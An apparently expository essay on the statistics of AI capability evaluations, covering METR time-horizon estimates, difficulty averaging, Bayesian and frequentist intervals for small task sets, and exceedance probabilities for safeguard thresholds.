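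Suppose the log odds of success on a task of length t and average difficulty are log(h/t), a slope of one, where h is the 50% horizon. Suppose also that the difficulties of tasks of the same length are normally distributed with a standard deviation s of 1.5 logits. For a task of average difficulty, 80% success requires log odds of log 4, or 1.39, so t is 0.25h.

At that length, a task of average difficulty has a success probability of 80%. The probability falls by 33 points, to 47%, for a task one standard deviation harder, but rises by only 15 points, to 95%, for a task one standard deviation easier. Hard tasks therefore lower the average more than easy tasks raise it, and the overall success rate is about 73%.

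No exact formula exists for the average of a logistic curve over a normal distribution, but a common approximation is

$$\int \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x - z)}}\; N(z \mid 0, s^2)\, \mathrm{d}z \;\approx\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/k}}, \qquad k = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi s^2}{8}}$$

Here x is the log odds on the average task. With s at 1.5, k is about 1.37. An 80% success rate on a random task requires x = 1.37 × 1.39 = 1.90, which puts t at 0.15 of the 50% horizon. For a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 80% horizon would be two and a half hours for the typical task and about an hour and a half for a random task. The two horizons are equal at 50% because the easy and hard tasks balance.

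Averaging makes the curve shallower, reducing its slope from 1 to 1/k, or 0.73. Fitting METR's two-parameter curve to a mixture of easy and hard tasks will therefore give a slope near 0.73, and the usual formula for the 80% horizon then gives about 0.15 without explicit integration.

The rare hard tasks matter even more at higher reliability. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were faulty, every system's success rate might stop at 98%, and every system's estimated 99% horizon would then be zero.

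### Moss's reanalysis and METR's replies

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. He fitted a Bayesian item-response model in which a task's difficulty depends on human time plus a random component. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic system from early 2025, he estimated an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes for a typical task and about 0.8 minutes for a random one. METR had published a horizon of about 15 minutes.

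Moss considers the random version the one that matters in practice, which seems right because users do not get to choose tasks of average difficulty. The choice also affects forecasts. If horizons keep growing exponentially, his model puts the mean date for a one-month 80% horizon at February 2029 for typical tasks and October 2030 for random ones. With a faster, quadratic trend in ability, the date for random tasks is about 11 months later than for typical ones.

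METR's Thomas Kwa replied that Moss had misread which version METR computes. METR fits its curve to every run on every task of a given length, so the hard tasks are already in the data. Kwa also doubted the low figures. For the newest system then in the analysis, which he took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the typical horizon was about 110 minutes, the random one was 5 minutes, and METR's figure was 42 minutes. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the shape of METR's curve already reflects the spread in difficulty. Moss accepted that METR does not compute the typical version, but doubted that a curve could capture the random one without an explicit integral.

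The logistic-normal approximation supports Kwa and Barry on this point, at least when difficulties are roughly normal. It also suggests that the spread of difficulties alone cannot produce a gap as large as Moss's. He estimated that one standard deviation of unexplained difficulty is equivalent to making a task 4.7 times as long. If every task has the same slope, a spread of this size separates the typical and random horizons by less than a factor of four. His two horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by a factor of about 26. Some of the remaining gap may arise because his model gives each task its own slope, and tasks with shallow slopes stay unreliable even when they are short.

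Barry proposed another cause. His own Bayesian model also averages over random tasks, yet its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice as long as METR's. He guessed that Moss's model had counted errors in the human times as differences in difficulty. Many of METR's times are expert guesses, and a task with a bad guess looks unusually easy or hard for its length. Barry measured the spread in difficulty only on tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

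Confusing ignorance with variation changes a published number here. According to Kwa, removing the errors in human times would steepen the curve and lengthen the 80% horizon, and removing the differences in difficulty would lengthen it again, but METR wants only the first correction. In the example above, suppose that the true human times also scatter around the recorded ones, with one in five off by more than a factor of four. Then the 80% horizon is about 0.12 of the 50% horizon with both sources of spread, 0.15 with only the differences in difficulty, and 0.25 with neither. An evaluator who wants to know about random tasks should report 0.15.

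Moss had said that about six minutes sounded short for the best systems of the time, and he later called 80% horizons largely "prior-driven". A random 80% horizon of 0.8 minutes implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails more than a fifth of attempts at one-minute tasks. Raw pass rates on short tasks can test this more directly than fitting another model can.

### An explicit integral over difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian avoid the ambiguity by averaging over tasks. They define the 80% horizon as the length t at which the expected success rate on a task drawn at random from those of length t equals 80%.

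They estimate the curve in two new ways. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Their Model 1 replaces the line with a monotone spline, a flexible curve that can only rise, and uses the same spline for every AI system. In Model 2, an item-response model, a task's difficulty θ is the spline's value at the task's human time, plus one random term that the task shares with its family and another of its own. The success curve for system j is then

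$$p_j(t) = \int \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_j - \beta\theta)}}\; N\!\left(\theta \mid f(\log_2 t),\; \sigma^2(t) + \tau^2(t)\right) \mathrm{d}\theta$$

Here αⱼ is the system's ability, β is a slope common to all systems, and f is the spline. The variances σ² and τ² describe how much tasks and families of the same length differ, and they can change with length. The integral is the earlier logistic-normal average, which software computes numerically.

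This integral accounts for variation but not for estimation uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian estimate αⱼ, β, f and the variances by maximum likelihood and treat them as known when they compute the curve. Their horizons are therefore point estimates for random tasks. A Bayesian version would repeat the calculation for every posterior draw to show how uncertain those estimates are.

The fitted spline rises steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in this range differ little in average difficulty for AI systems, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes required much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The new models changed the estimates most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some estimates outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new curves are nearly the same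 for the strongest systems.

To find out which curves predict best, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups, and scored its predictions on the fifth. Keeping families together prevents a model from scoring well because it was fitted to a near-copy of the test task. One of their scores tests a horizon directly. For the 80% horizon, it gives a penalty of 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer task. The expected penalty is lowest when the horizon is the length at which the success rate is exactly 80%, so the score favours the random-task horizon over the typical-task horizon, which is too long.

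They used four scores, including this one at 50% and at 80%, and three ways of weighting the tasks. On all 12 combinations, both new models had better average scores than a version of METR's curve with a single slope shared by all systems. That version beat METR's original on 11 of the 12. The new models' advantage appears when all the systems are pooled; for most individual systems, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The scores give little reason to revise the horizon of any particular recent system.

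Nguyen and Fithian also found that Model 2's abilities αⱼ, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Model 2's own horizons match them less well. METR's figures may therefore work better as a general ability score than as literal task lengths, especially for systems in the flat region.

### The choice of task population

Any average over tasks needs weights, and the weights determine which population the result describes. Suppose an AI system solves all 16 tasks in one family and fails four unrelated tasks, each the only member of its family. Counting every task equally gives a success rate of 80%, counting every family equally gives 20%, and METR's square-root weighting gives 50%. Each is a valid estimate of success on a different mixture of future tasks. Nguyen and Fithian used all three weightings because no single one was obviously right.

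Real task sets also differ from a random sample in ways that reweighting cannot correct. METR says it mostly writes tasks that AI systems cannot do yet but may be able to do within one or two years, which can introduce selection bias even when the designers try to be fair. It also writes tasks that software can score automatically. Developers train AI systems heavily on this kind of work, so scores on these tasks may overstate how well the systems do on messier ones.

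Differences between fields can be much larger than the statistical error. METR's bootstrap intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, and METR says the choice of tasks is the main source of that uncertainty. The bootstrap can only resample tasks that METR already has. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

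## Point estimates, intervals and threshold probabilities from few tasks

Once evaluators have chosen a task population and integrated out the nuisance parameters, they have a marginal posterior for one quantity, such as the success rate on new tasks. They usually publish a best estimate and an interval, and sometimes the probability that the quantity exceeds a threshold. With only ten tasks, common summaries of the same posterior can differ enough to change a decision.

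### What each point estimate minimises

The best point estimate depends on the loss function, which assigns a cost to every possible error. Write θ for the true success rate and e for the reported one. If the cost is the squared error, its expected value splits into two parts:

$$E\big[(e-\theta)^2 \mid y\big] = (e-\bar\theta)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid y)$$

Here θ̄ is the posterior mean. The variance does not depend on e, so the best report is the mean.

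The posterior mean of a success rate is also the probability that the system solves the next task. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, use it to predict an AI system's passes and failures on a benchmark from at most 31 earlier results. With a uniform prior, the mean after s successes in n attempts is (s + 1)/(n + 2). *Don't Pass@k* (2025) shows that ranking systems by this mean gives the same order as ranking them by average score.

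For a dangerous capability, underestimating is usually worse than overestimating. Suppose each percentage point of underestimation costs k times as much as a point of overestimation. Raising the report slightly saves k units if θ is above e and costs one unit if θ is below it. At the best report the two effects balance:

$$k\,P(\theta > e \mid y) = P(\theta < e \mid y) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\theta < e \mid y) = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

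The best report is therefore the k/(k + 1) quantile. If both errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the best report is the median, which minimises the expected absolute error. If underestimating is nine times as bad as overestimating by the same amount, k is 9 and the best report is the 90th percentile. Somebody has to choose k. A capable system and a barely tested one can both have a high 90th percentile, so that figure is most useful next to the median.

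The mode is the best report only if a value very close to the truth earns full credit and any other value earns none. The expected credit is then the width of the full-credit range times the posterior density at the reported value e, so it is largest at the mode. It is hard to think of a safety decision with this loss function, because an error of two percentage points is nearly always better than an error of 40.

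### Zero successes in ten

If an AI system fails all ten tasks in a test and the prior is uniform, the posterior density of its success rate θ is 11(1 − θ)¹⁰, and the probability that θ exceeds any value x is (1 − x)¹¹. The table also shows the results for the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) and gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1.

| | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
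| Mode | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 6.1% | 2.2% |
| Mean | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| Equal-tailed 95% interval | 0.2% to 28.5% | 0.005% to 21.7% |
| Highest-density 95% interval | 0 to 23.8% | 0 to 17.1% |

An equal-tailed 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. Here the density is highest at zero, so the interval excludes the most probable value and the values just above it. A reader could take the lower limit of 0.2% as evidence that the system sometimes succeeds, although it failed every task. The 95% highest-density interval contains the values with the highest density, so it starts at zero and is the narrowest interval that holds 95% of the probability.

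The highest-density interval has the same weakness as the mode, because it depends on the scale. If the analyst works with log odds instead of success rates, the mode under the uniform prior moves from 0 to 8.3%, and the highest-density interval can no longer include zero. The median and the equal-tailed interval give the same success rates on both scales. With zero successes, the simplest solution is to publish a one-sided limit, such as "95% probability that the rate is below 23.8%". This limit equals the upper end of the highest-density interval on the success-rate scale, but it does not depend on the scale.

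Both priors are meant to express ignorance, yet one gives a median nearly three times the other's. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that noninformative priors can give conflicting results when there are no successes, and recommends using available information to form the prior. Among the noninformative priors, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, support the uniform one. One reason to be wary of the Jeffreys prior here is that its density is infinite at zero, which reinforces the impression that the success rate is extremely low. A third candidate, flat in the log odds, is unusable here because its posterior after ten failures has infinite total probability.

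The difference matters if someone may try again. Under the uniform prior, the probability of at least one success in the next m attempts at new tasks is

$$1 - \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^m\, 11(1-\theta)^{10}\, d\theta = \frac{m}{m+11}$$

For another ten attempts this is 48%. Under the Jeffreys prior it is 29%, and under the mode taken literally it is zero.

### How often intervals contain the true value

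An interval's coverage is the share of repeated evaluations in which it contains the true value. The most common interval in AI evaluation is the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 estimated standard errors from the observed share p̂:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If the system fails every task, p̂ and the width of the interval are both zero, so the formula implies certainty that the success rate is zero.

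Bowyer and colleagues tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then calculated intervals for every evaluation at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how many contained the true rate.

Intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The problem is far worse in small tests, partly because both methods give zero-width intervals when every question is passed or every question is failed. If true rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, every number of successes from 0 to n is equally likely, so a share 2/(n + 1) of evaluations are all passes or all failures.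 That is half of the evaluations with 3 questions and 18% of those with 10. The bootstrap gives zero-width intervals in these cases because resampling ten failures, for example, always yields ten failures.

Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior and Wilson intervals both had nearly the right coverage at every sample size. The Wilson interval contains every rate θ for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of θ, with the standard error calculated from θ. For zero successes in ten, it runs from 0 to 27.8%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", was wider than necessary.

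The Bayesian intervals had an advantage over the Wilson interval because the simulation drew the true rates from the same prior that the analysis used. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated true rates clustered around one half, around a high value and around a low value. In those simulations, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small tests, but the excess width disappeared fairly quickly as the number of questions grew.

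Good average coverage can also hide poor coverage at particular true rates. With ten tasks and a uniform prior, the equal-tailed interval never contains a true rate below 0.23%, because this is its lower limit even after ten failures. Its coverage is therefore zero for a system that cannot do the tasks. This matters little if readers care about the upper limit, but it is another reason to prefer a one-sided limit when there are no successes.

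In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed that the coverage of the normal-approximation interval does not improve steadily as the sample grows. For a true rate of 0.5%, the coverage of the 95% interval is 94.5% at 591 attempts but 79.2% at 592. It drops because about 15% of evaluations have exactly one success, and the upper end of their interval moves from just above 0.5% to just below it. For up to 40 attempts, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the equal-tailed interval with a Jeffreys prior.

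### Clustered questions

These intervals treat results as independent, so they do not suit clustered questions. Bowyer and colleagues model clustering with a parameter d, which controls how much success rates vary between clusters. They drew d from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The correlation between two results in the same cluster is 1/(d + 1), which averaged about 0.6. At that level, five questions about one passage give about as much information as one and a half independent questions.

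The usual remedy enlarges the standard error to allow for correlation within clusters, but in small samples neither this nor the Wilson interval gave the right coverage. The coverage of the Bayesian cluster model stayed close to the stated level even when the true success rates did not come from a uniform distribution. In the tests with fixed success rates, however, d still came from the prior that the analysis assumed, so those tests are weak evidence about clusters that are much more or much less alike than expected.

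### The frequentist reply

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, agrees that small evaluations need better intervals but prefers frequentist ones. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses a statistical method automatically. To select the defaults for pass-or-fail results, Arawjo simulated evaluations at 12 fixed success rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of rate and sample size. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals:

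| Interval | Average coverage | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 89.0% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% |

Seven of the 12 rates are within ten percentage points of 0 or 1, which makes this a harder test than uniformly spread rates would. The test is also relevant because a dangerous capability may be rare when evaluators first look for it.

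The uniform prior can do this badly with ten tasks and a true rate of 2%. The interval after zero successes contains 2%, but after one success its lower limit is 2.3%. The interval therefore contains the true rate only when every attempt fails, which happens 82% of the time. The Wilson interval after one success starts at 1.8%, so it still contains 2%.

Arawjo found that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals had the best overall scores on simulated pass-or-fail data, and chose Wilson because Jeffreys is Bayesian. Arawjo does not always avoid Bayesian methods, since evalstats uses a Bayesian interval for differences between ratings on a five-point scale. For comparing two systems on the same questions, Arawjo prefers a frequentist method, whose lowest coverage was 91.7%, to the Bayesian one proposed by Bowyer and colleagues, whose lowest was 89.0%.

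The disagreement is partly about whether to judge an interval by its average or worst-case coverage. Average coverage is a sensible criterion if the prior describes the systems evaluators encounter. Worst-case coverage is safer if nobody trusts the prior, and on that criterion the Wilson interval is the better default for a single success rate. But the Wilson interval does not give the probability that the rate exceeds a threshold, and it does not extend easily to quantities that depend on several unknowns, such as the success rate on a two-stage task.

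Evalstats also does not report statistics for fewer than 15 tasks. This would stop people from over-interpreting ten results, but a developer with ten results still has to decide whether to release the system. An interval from 0 to 28% at least shows that the test has not ruled out substantial ability.

### A few attempts at each task

Evaluators can often run only a few attempts at each task but want to know what would happen over many more. Extrapolating from each task's observed success rate can give badly wrong estimates. A system with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt fails all of its first five attempts 59% of the time. Its observed rate is then zero, which implies that it would never succeed, although it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 60 attempts.

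Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, avoid this by estimating how success rates vary across tasks. They assume that the rates come from a mixture of up to four beta distributions, and choose the mixture that makes the observed counts most likely after integrating out each task's own rate. If the components have weights w and parameters α and β, the probability of at least one success in m attempts at a random task is

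$$1 - \sum_h w_h\, \frac{B(\alpha_h,\; \beta_h + m)}{B(\alpha_h,\; \beta_h)}$$

where B is the beta function. This is an average over tasks, so tasks that the system failed five times still contribute some chance of success.

They tested the method on 104 combinations of AI system and benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts at each task. From five attempts, they predicted two measures of performance over 60 attempts: the chance that every attempt succeeds, and the chance of at least one success, averaged over all numbers of attempts up to 60. On 30 mathematics tasks, the method's average error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 12.9 when using the observed rates. On 3,600 science questions, it was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7.

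The intervals are much wider than these errors suggest. On a mathematics contest with 30 tasks and five attempts at each, they were 25 to 30 percentage points wide, because they included uncertainty about the choice of tasks. For all 20 systems tested, the interval contained the result from 80 attempts at each task. However, those attempts were at the same 30 tasks, so the test left out error from the choice of tasks, which is one of the main sources of error the intervals allow for. The intervals should therefore have contained the result more than 95% of the time.

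The method is useful mainly for extrapolation. When evaluators have already made at least as many attempts per task as the number they want to predict results for, Tironi and colleagues recommend estimating the probability directly from the data. The model also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent given the task's success rate, which could be false if an attacker learns from each failed attempt.

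### The two-stage task

The earlier two-stage task, with ten attempts in all, had a joint mode of 0.12 and a marginal mode of 0.086. The other summaries of the same marginal posterior are higher:

| What the report should minimise | Best report | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing a near-exact hit | Mode | 0.086 |
| Absolute error | Median | 0.14 |
| Squared error | Mean | 0.163 |
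| Error, with underestimates costing 4 times as much | 80th percentile | 0.25 |
| Error, with underestimates costing 9 times as much | 90th percentile | 0.31 |

The posterior means of the two stage rates are 4/7 and 2/7. The rates are independent in the posterior, so the mean of their product is 8/49, or about 0.163. This is also the probability that the system completes both stages on its next full attempt.

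The marginal mode is the most probable single value, but there is a 73% probability that the true rate is higher. The probability that the marginal mode is within one percentage point of the true rate is only about 9%. The joint mode, 0.12, is also more likely to be too low than too high, with a 58% probability that the true rate exceeds it.

The equal-tailed 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.43, while the highest-density 95% interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.37. The highest-density interval includes more of the very low rates and stops earlier at the top, so a reader who treats the upper end as a cautious estimate would get a less cautious answer from it.

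Combining cautious figures for each stage makes the upper limit for the whole task too high. The 95th percentile is 0.85 for the first stage and 0.58 for the second, which multiply to 0.49. The posterior gives only a 1% chance of a whole-task rate that high, and the actual 95th percentile is 0.37. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly warns about using 95% upper bounds in later predictions or decisions, and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

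### Probabilities of crossing a threshold

Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards for any system with an overall success rate above 0.2. Comparing the joint mode of 0.12 with this threshold suggests that the system is safely below it. The exceedance probability, which is the posterior probability that the rate is above the threshold, gives a less comfortable answer:

$$P(\theta > 0.2 \mid y) = \int_{0.2}^{1} p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta \approx 0.31$$

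An analyst with posterior draws multiplies the two stage rates in each draw and calculates the share of products above 0.2. With 2,000 independent draws, the simulation error in this share is about one percentage point.

A point estimate cannot replace the exceedance probability because it doesn't show how wide the posterior is. With the same success rates over 50 attempts per stage, the joint mode would be unchanged, but the exceedance probability would be about 3%. An interval is more informative, but it doesn't determine the exceedance probability, which could be 5% or 31% when a 95% interval contains the threshold.

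Whether 31% is high enough to require safeguards depends on the costs. Suppose leaving out necessary safeguards costs k times as much as adding unnecessary ones. Adding them has the lower expected cost if

$$P(\theta > T \mid y) > \frac{1}{k+1}$$

where T is the threshold. With k equal to 9, the developer should add safeguards whenever the exceedance probability is above 10%. This is the same as asking whether the 90th percentile is above the threshold, so the asymmetric point estimate and the exceedance probability lead to the same action. (A policy with several thresholds needs one such probability for each.)

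The main objection to reporting an exceedance probability is that it depends on the prior. In the example with ten failures, the probability that the success rate exceeds 10% is 31% under the uniform prior and 14% under the Jeffreys prior. A developer who adds safeguards when this probability reaches 20% would add them under the uniform prior but not under the Jeffreys prior. A company could also choose the more convenient prior after seeing the results.

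A frequentist can avoid the prior by reporting that a system with a success rate of exactly 10% would fail all ten tasks 35% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence against that rate. But the 35% is not the probability that the rate exceeds 10%, and the developer must still judge that probability, at least informally, to weigh the consequences.

The objection is strongest when there are no successes. In the two-stage task, which had some successes at both stages, replacing the uniform priors with Jeffreys priors lowers the exceedance probability only from 31% to 26%. The prior still matters. Before any attempts, uniform priors on the two stages imply a 48% chance that the overall rate exceeds 0.2, while a uniform prior directly on the overall rate implies 80%. Publishing the exceedance probability from both before and after the data shows readers how much the evaluation changed it.

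The prior affects the change in the odds less than it affects the final probability. For ten failures and a threshold of 10%, the uniform prior starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the rate is above the threshold, and the data reduce these odds by a factor of about 20. The Jeffreys prior starts with odds of about 3.9 to 1, and the data reduce them by a factor of about 24. A reader who starts with different odds can divide them by a factor in that range to get a reasonable approximation of the final odds.

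More data also reduce the effect of the prior. Ergun and colleagues show that if two beta priors have different means but each carry the weight of κ observations, the difference between their posterior means after n results is exactly κ/(κ + n) of the original difference. With κ equal to 2, changing the prior mean from 10% to 90% moves the estimate by about 13 percentage points after ten results and by less than 5 after 31. When they replayed 79 combinations of system and benchmark with different prior means, the prediction errors after 31 results were almost identical. A prior with the weight of 32 observations did noticeably worse.

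These results concern average prediction errors. The probability that a success rate exceeds a low threshold can remain sensitive to the prior for longer. If a system fails every task, it takes 28 failures under the uniform prior before the probability that its success rate exceeds 10% falls below 5%, but only about 18 under the Jeffreys prior.

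## How an uncertain slope moves a time-horizon estimate

A prior can also matter in an evaluation with hundreds of tasks if few of them are informative about the quantity being estimated. METR's time-horizon fit uses 228 tasks, but the strongest AI systems solve nearly all of them. In March 2026 METR corrected a software mistake that had in effect placed an unintended prior on the slope of the success curve. The correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, although the slope is only a nuisance parameter here and no system's results had changed.

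### Why slope and horizon become correlated

In METR's fit, the log odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time t rises:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,(\log h - \log t)$$

Here h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. Choose a task length t₀ where results are plentiful, and call the log odds of success there a. Substituting t₀ into the equation and solving for the horizon gives

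$$\log h = \log t_0 + \frac{a}{b}$$

Many tasks are about t₀ long, so the data determine a fairly well. If the system usually succeeds at t₀, a is positive, so a smaller b gives a longer horizon. The fit extends a line from t₀ to the task length at which success falls to one half, and a shallower line reaches one half at a greater length.

The next table uses invented numbers that resemble those for Claude Opus 4.6. All three curves have a 75% success rate on two-hour tasks:

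| Slope | Success at 5 minutes | Success at 16 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 51% | 17.2 hours | 64 minutes |
| 0.6 | 95% | 46% | 12.0 hours | 71 minutes |
| 0.7 | 96% | 41% | 9.3 hours | 77 minutes |

The 50% horizon nearly doubles from the bottom row to the top, while the 80% horizon falls slightly because it is close to two hours, where the curves meet. Testing the system on very long tasks would be the best way to tell the curves apart. But distinguishing a 51% success rate from a 41% one with reasonable confidence takes about 100 independent results, and METR has far fewer tasks than that near 16 hours. When METR (2026) released the current task set, it acknowledged that the set contained relatively few tasks the newest systems could not do. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its web page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these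 tasks.

For a weak system the correlation has the opposite sign. Most tasks are longer than its horizon, so a is negative and a shallower slope makes the horizon shorter. If a system's horizon is near the middle of the task lengths, a is close to zero and the slope hardly affects the horizon.

### The penalty METR removed

A March 2026 note for METR by Alexander Barry, the statistician who had replied to Moss, explains the mistake. METR had meant to choose the h and b that made the observed results most likely. Until 3 March its software instead maximised

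$$C \cdot \log L(h, b) - b^2, \qquad C = 10$$

where L is the weighted likelihood. Penalties of this kind are common in machine learning because they stop a fit from following noise too closely. Dividing by C leaves the best fit unchanged and gives log L − b²/10. This is the logarithm of a posterior density, up to a constant, if the prior on b is normal with a mean of zero and a variance of 5. The published horizon was therefore the joint mode under that prior.

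Barry calls shrinking the slope toward zero "not well motivated". A slope of zero would mean that a system is as likely to complete a week-long task as a one-minute task, which nobody believes.

The penalty's effect on the slope depends on the total weight given to the data as well as on C, and METR's formula gives the task weights only up to a constant factor. With all 228 tasks at full weight, a prior with a variance of 5 should barely affect a slope of about 0.6. An effect of 20% therefore implies that the software scaled the weights down, so that the tasks counted as far fewer than 228.

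The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. As expected from the correlation, it tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong systems and shorten those of weak ones, with less effect in between. It also generally lowered 80% horizons. METR's code still contains the penalty, but C is now 100,000, so the penalty has a negligible effect.

### Changing the prior and integrating over the slope

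The old and new figures in METR's correction are both joint modes, because METR changed the prior but still did not integrate over the slope. The difference between them is therefore not an example of the gap between joint and marginal modes.

The invented example can separate the two effects. Suppose the posterior for the log odds at two hours is normal with mean 1.075 and standard deviation 0.23. The posterior for the slope is normal with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.13, and the two are independent. The slope and the logarithm of the horizon then have a correlation of about −0.7. To imitate METR's penalty, add a normal prior on the slope that is centred on zero and narrow enough to pull the estimate down to 0.55:

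| | Horizon at the joint mode | Marginal mode of log horizon | Marginal median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 12.0 hours | 10.4 hours | 12.0 hours |
| With the penalty | 14.1 hours | 11.9 hours | 14.1 hours |

METR's correction moves the estimate from the bottom of the first column to the top, while integrating over the slope moves it from the first column to one of the others. The penalty lengthens the horizon in all three columns, so integration would not have corrected the mistake.

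Integrating over the slope would mainly change the interval. With the slope fixed at 0.60, the 95% interval for the horizon would be 5.7–25 hours. Integrating without the penalty widens it to 5.1–62 hours. The lower limit barely moves because a short horizon is close to two hours, and the slope matters little over that distance. The posterior also gives a probability of about 10% that the horizon exceeds 30 hours, which is longer than any task in METR's set.

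Integration requires more care with the prior than maximisation does. METR's fit corresponds to a flat prior on the slope and on the logarithm of the horizon, which works for maximisation but gives a marginal posterior with infinite total probability. As the slope approaches zero, the curve flattens into a constant success rate. That fits the data badly, but its likelihood stays above zero, while the range of horizons that fit about equally well grows without limit. The example avoids this by using a flat prior on the log odds at two hours instead of on the log horizon. A prior on the slope that vanishes quickly enough at zero would also work, as would bounding the horizon above and below.

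### Failures on easy tasks

With few long tasks to determine the slope, the fit relies heavily on short ones. Barry tested this by changing every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitting the curve. Although this only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. These figures imply the slope rose from about 0.6 to more than 0.9.

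A failure on a very short task makes the fitted slope shallower because the logistic curve approaches 100% very quickly as tasks get shorter. A steep curve might predict 99.9% success on a one-minute task. If the system fails once, the log likelihood falls by 6.9, ten times as much as for a failure on a task with even odds. A shallower slope avoids such large penalties, but it also lengthens the predicted horizon at the other end of the curve.

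This makes the 12-hour figure hard to defend as a literal task length. A careless error on a trivial task is evidence about reliability, and should not suggest that the system can do longer tasks. Barry found that when he altered the short tasks, only Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped by a large amount, probably because that model was closest to the limit of the task set.

### Other curves and a shared slope

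Barry also fitted several other curves. Some allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, for example by capping the success rate at 99.5%. Some were fitted by minimising squared errors, which reduces the effect of a single surprising failure. Others smooth the observed success rates without using a formula for the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other systems varied less.

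One alternative gives every AI system the same slope, estimated from all their results together. To compare the methods, Barry left out one task family at a time, refitted the curve, and predicted the system's results on the missing family. The shared slope had the lowest prediction error on both measures he used. Nguyen and Fithian later reached nearly the same result with their own tests.

Barry first tried pulling each system's slope toward the average slope instead of toward zero. Predictions kept improving as he increased the pull, which in the limit gives every system the same, average slope. A prior on the slope was therefore a good idea, but METR's should have been centred on the average instead of zero.

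Barry's figures imply a 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 8.4 hours with a shared slope and 12 hours with its own slope. The 99.5% cap alone gives about 11.2 hours. Sharing a slope nearly eliminates the uncertainty about it, so the interval for the horizon should also narrow. The narrower interval is an advantage only if systems have similar slopes. Good average predictions from a shared slope show that the separate estimates are noisy, but the true slopes may still differ, for example if a new system has an unusual mix of skills.

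A theory of how AI systems fail could also supply a prior, but it may not narrow down the slope much. One such theory is that a system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of METR's form with a slope of 1 or less could arise this way, provided that the failure rate varies suitably between tasks. The theory is therefore compatible with slopes of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7.

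The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out reduces the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes almost all of this drop to high scores on five tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. The scores seem legitimate, so the drop mostly shows how much the estimate depends on a few tasks.

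### Errors in the human times

The fit also treats each task's human time as exact. Errors in these times flatten the curve, because they mix some short tasks in with the long ones and vice versa. For a system near the limit of the task set, a flatter curve means a longer 50% horizon.

The longest recorded task times are also too high on average, since a task can be near the top of the list because somebody overestimated how long it takes people. In forum comments, Barry says that only about five of the 30 longest tasks have times from people who completed them.

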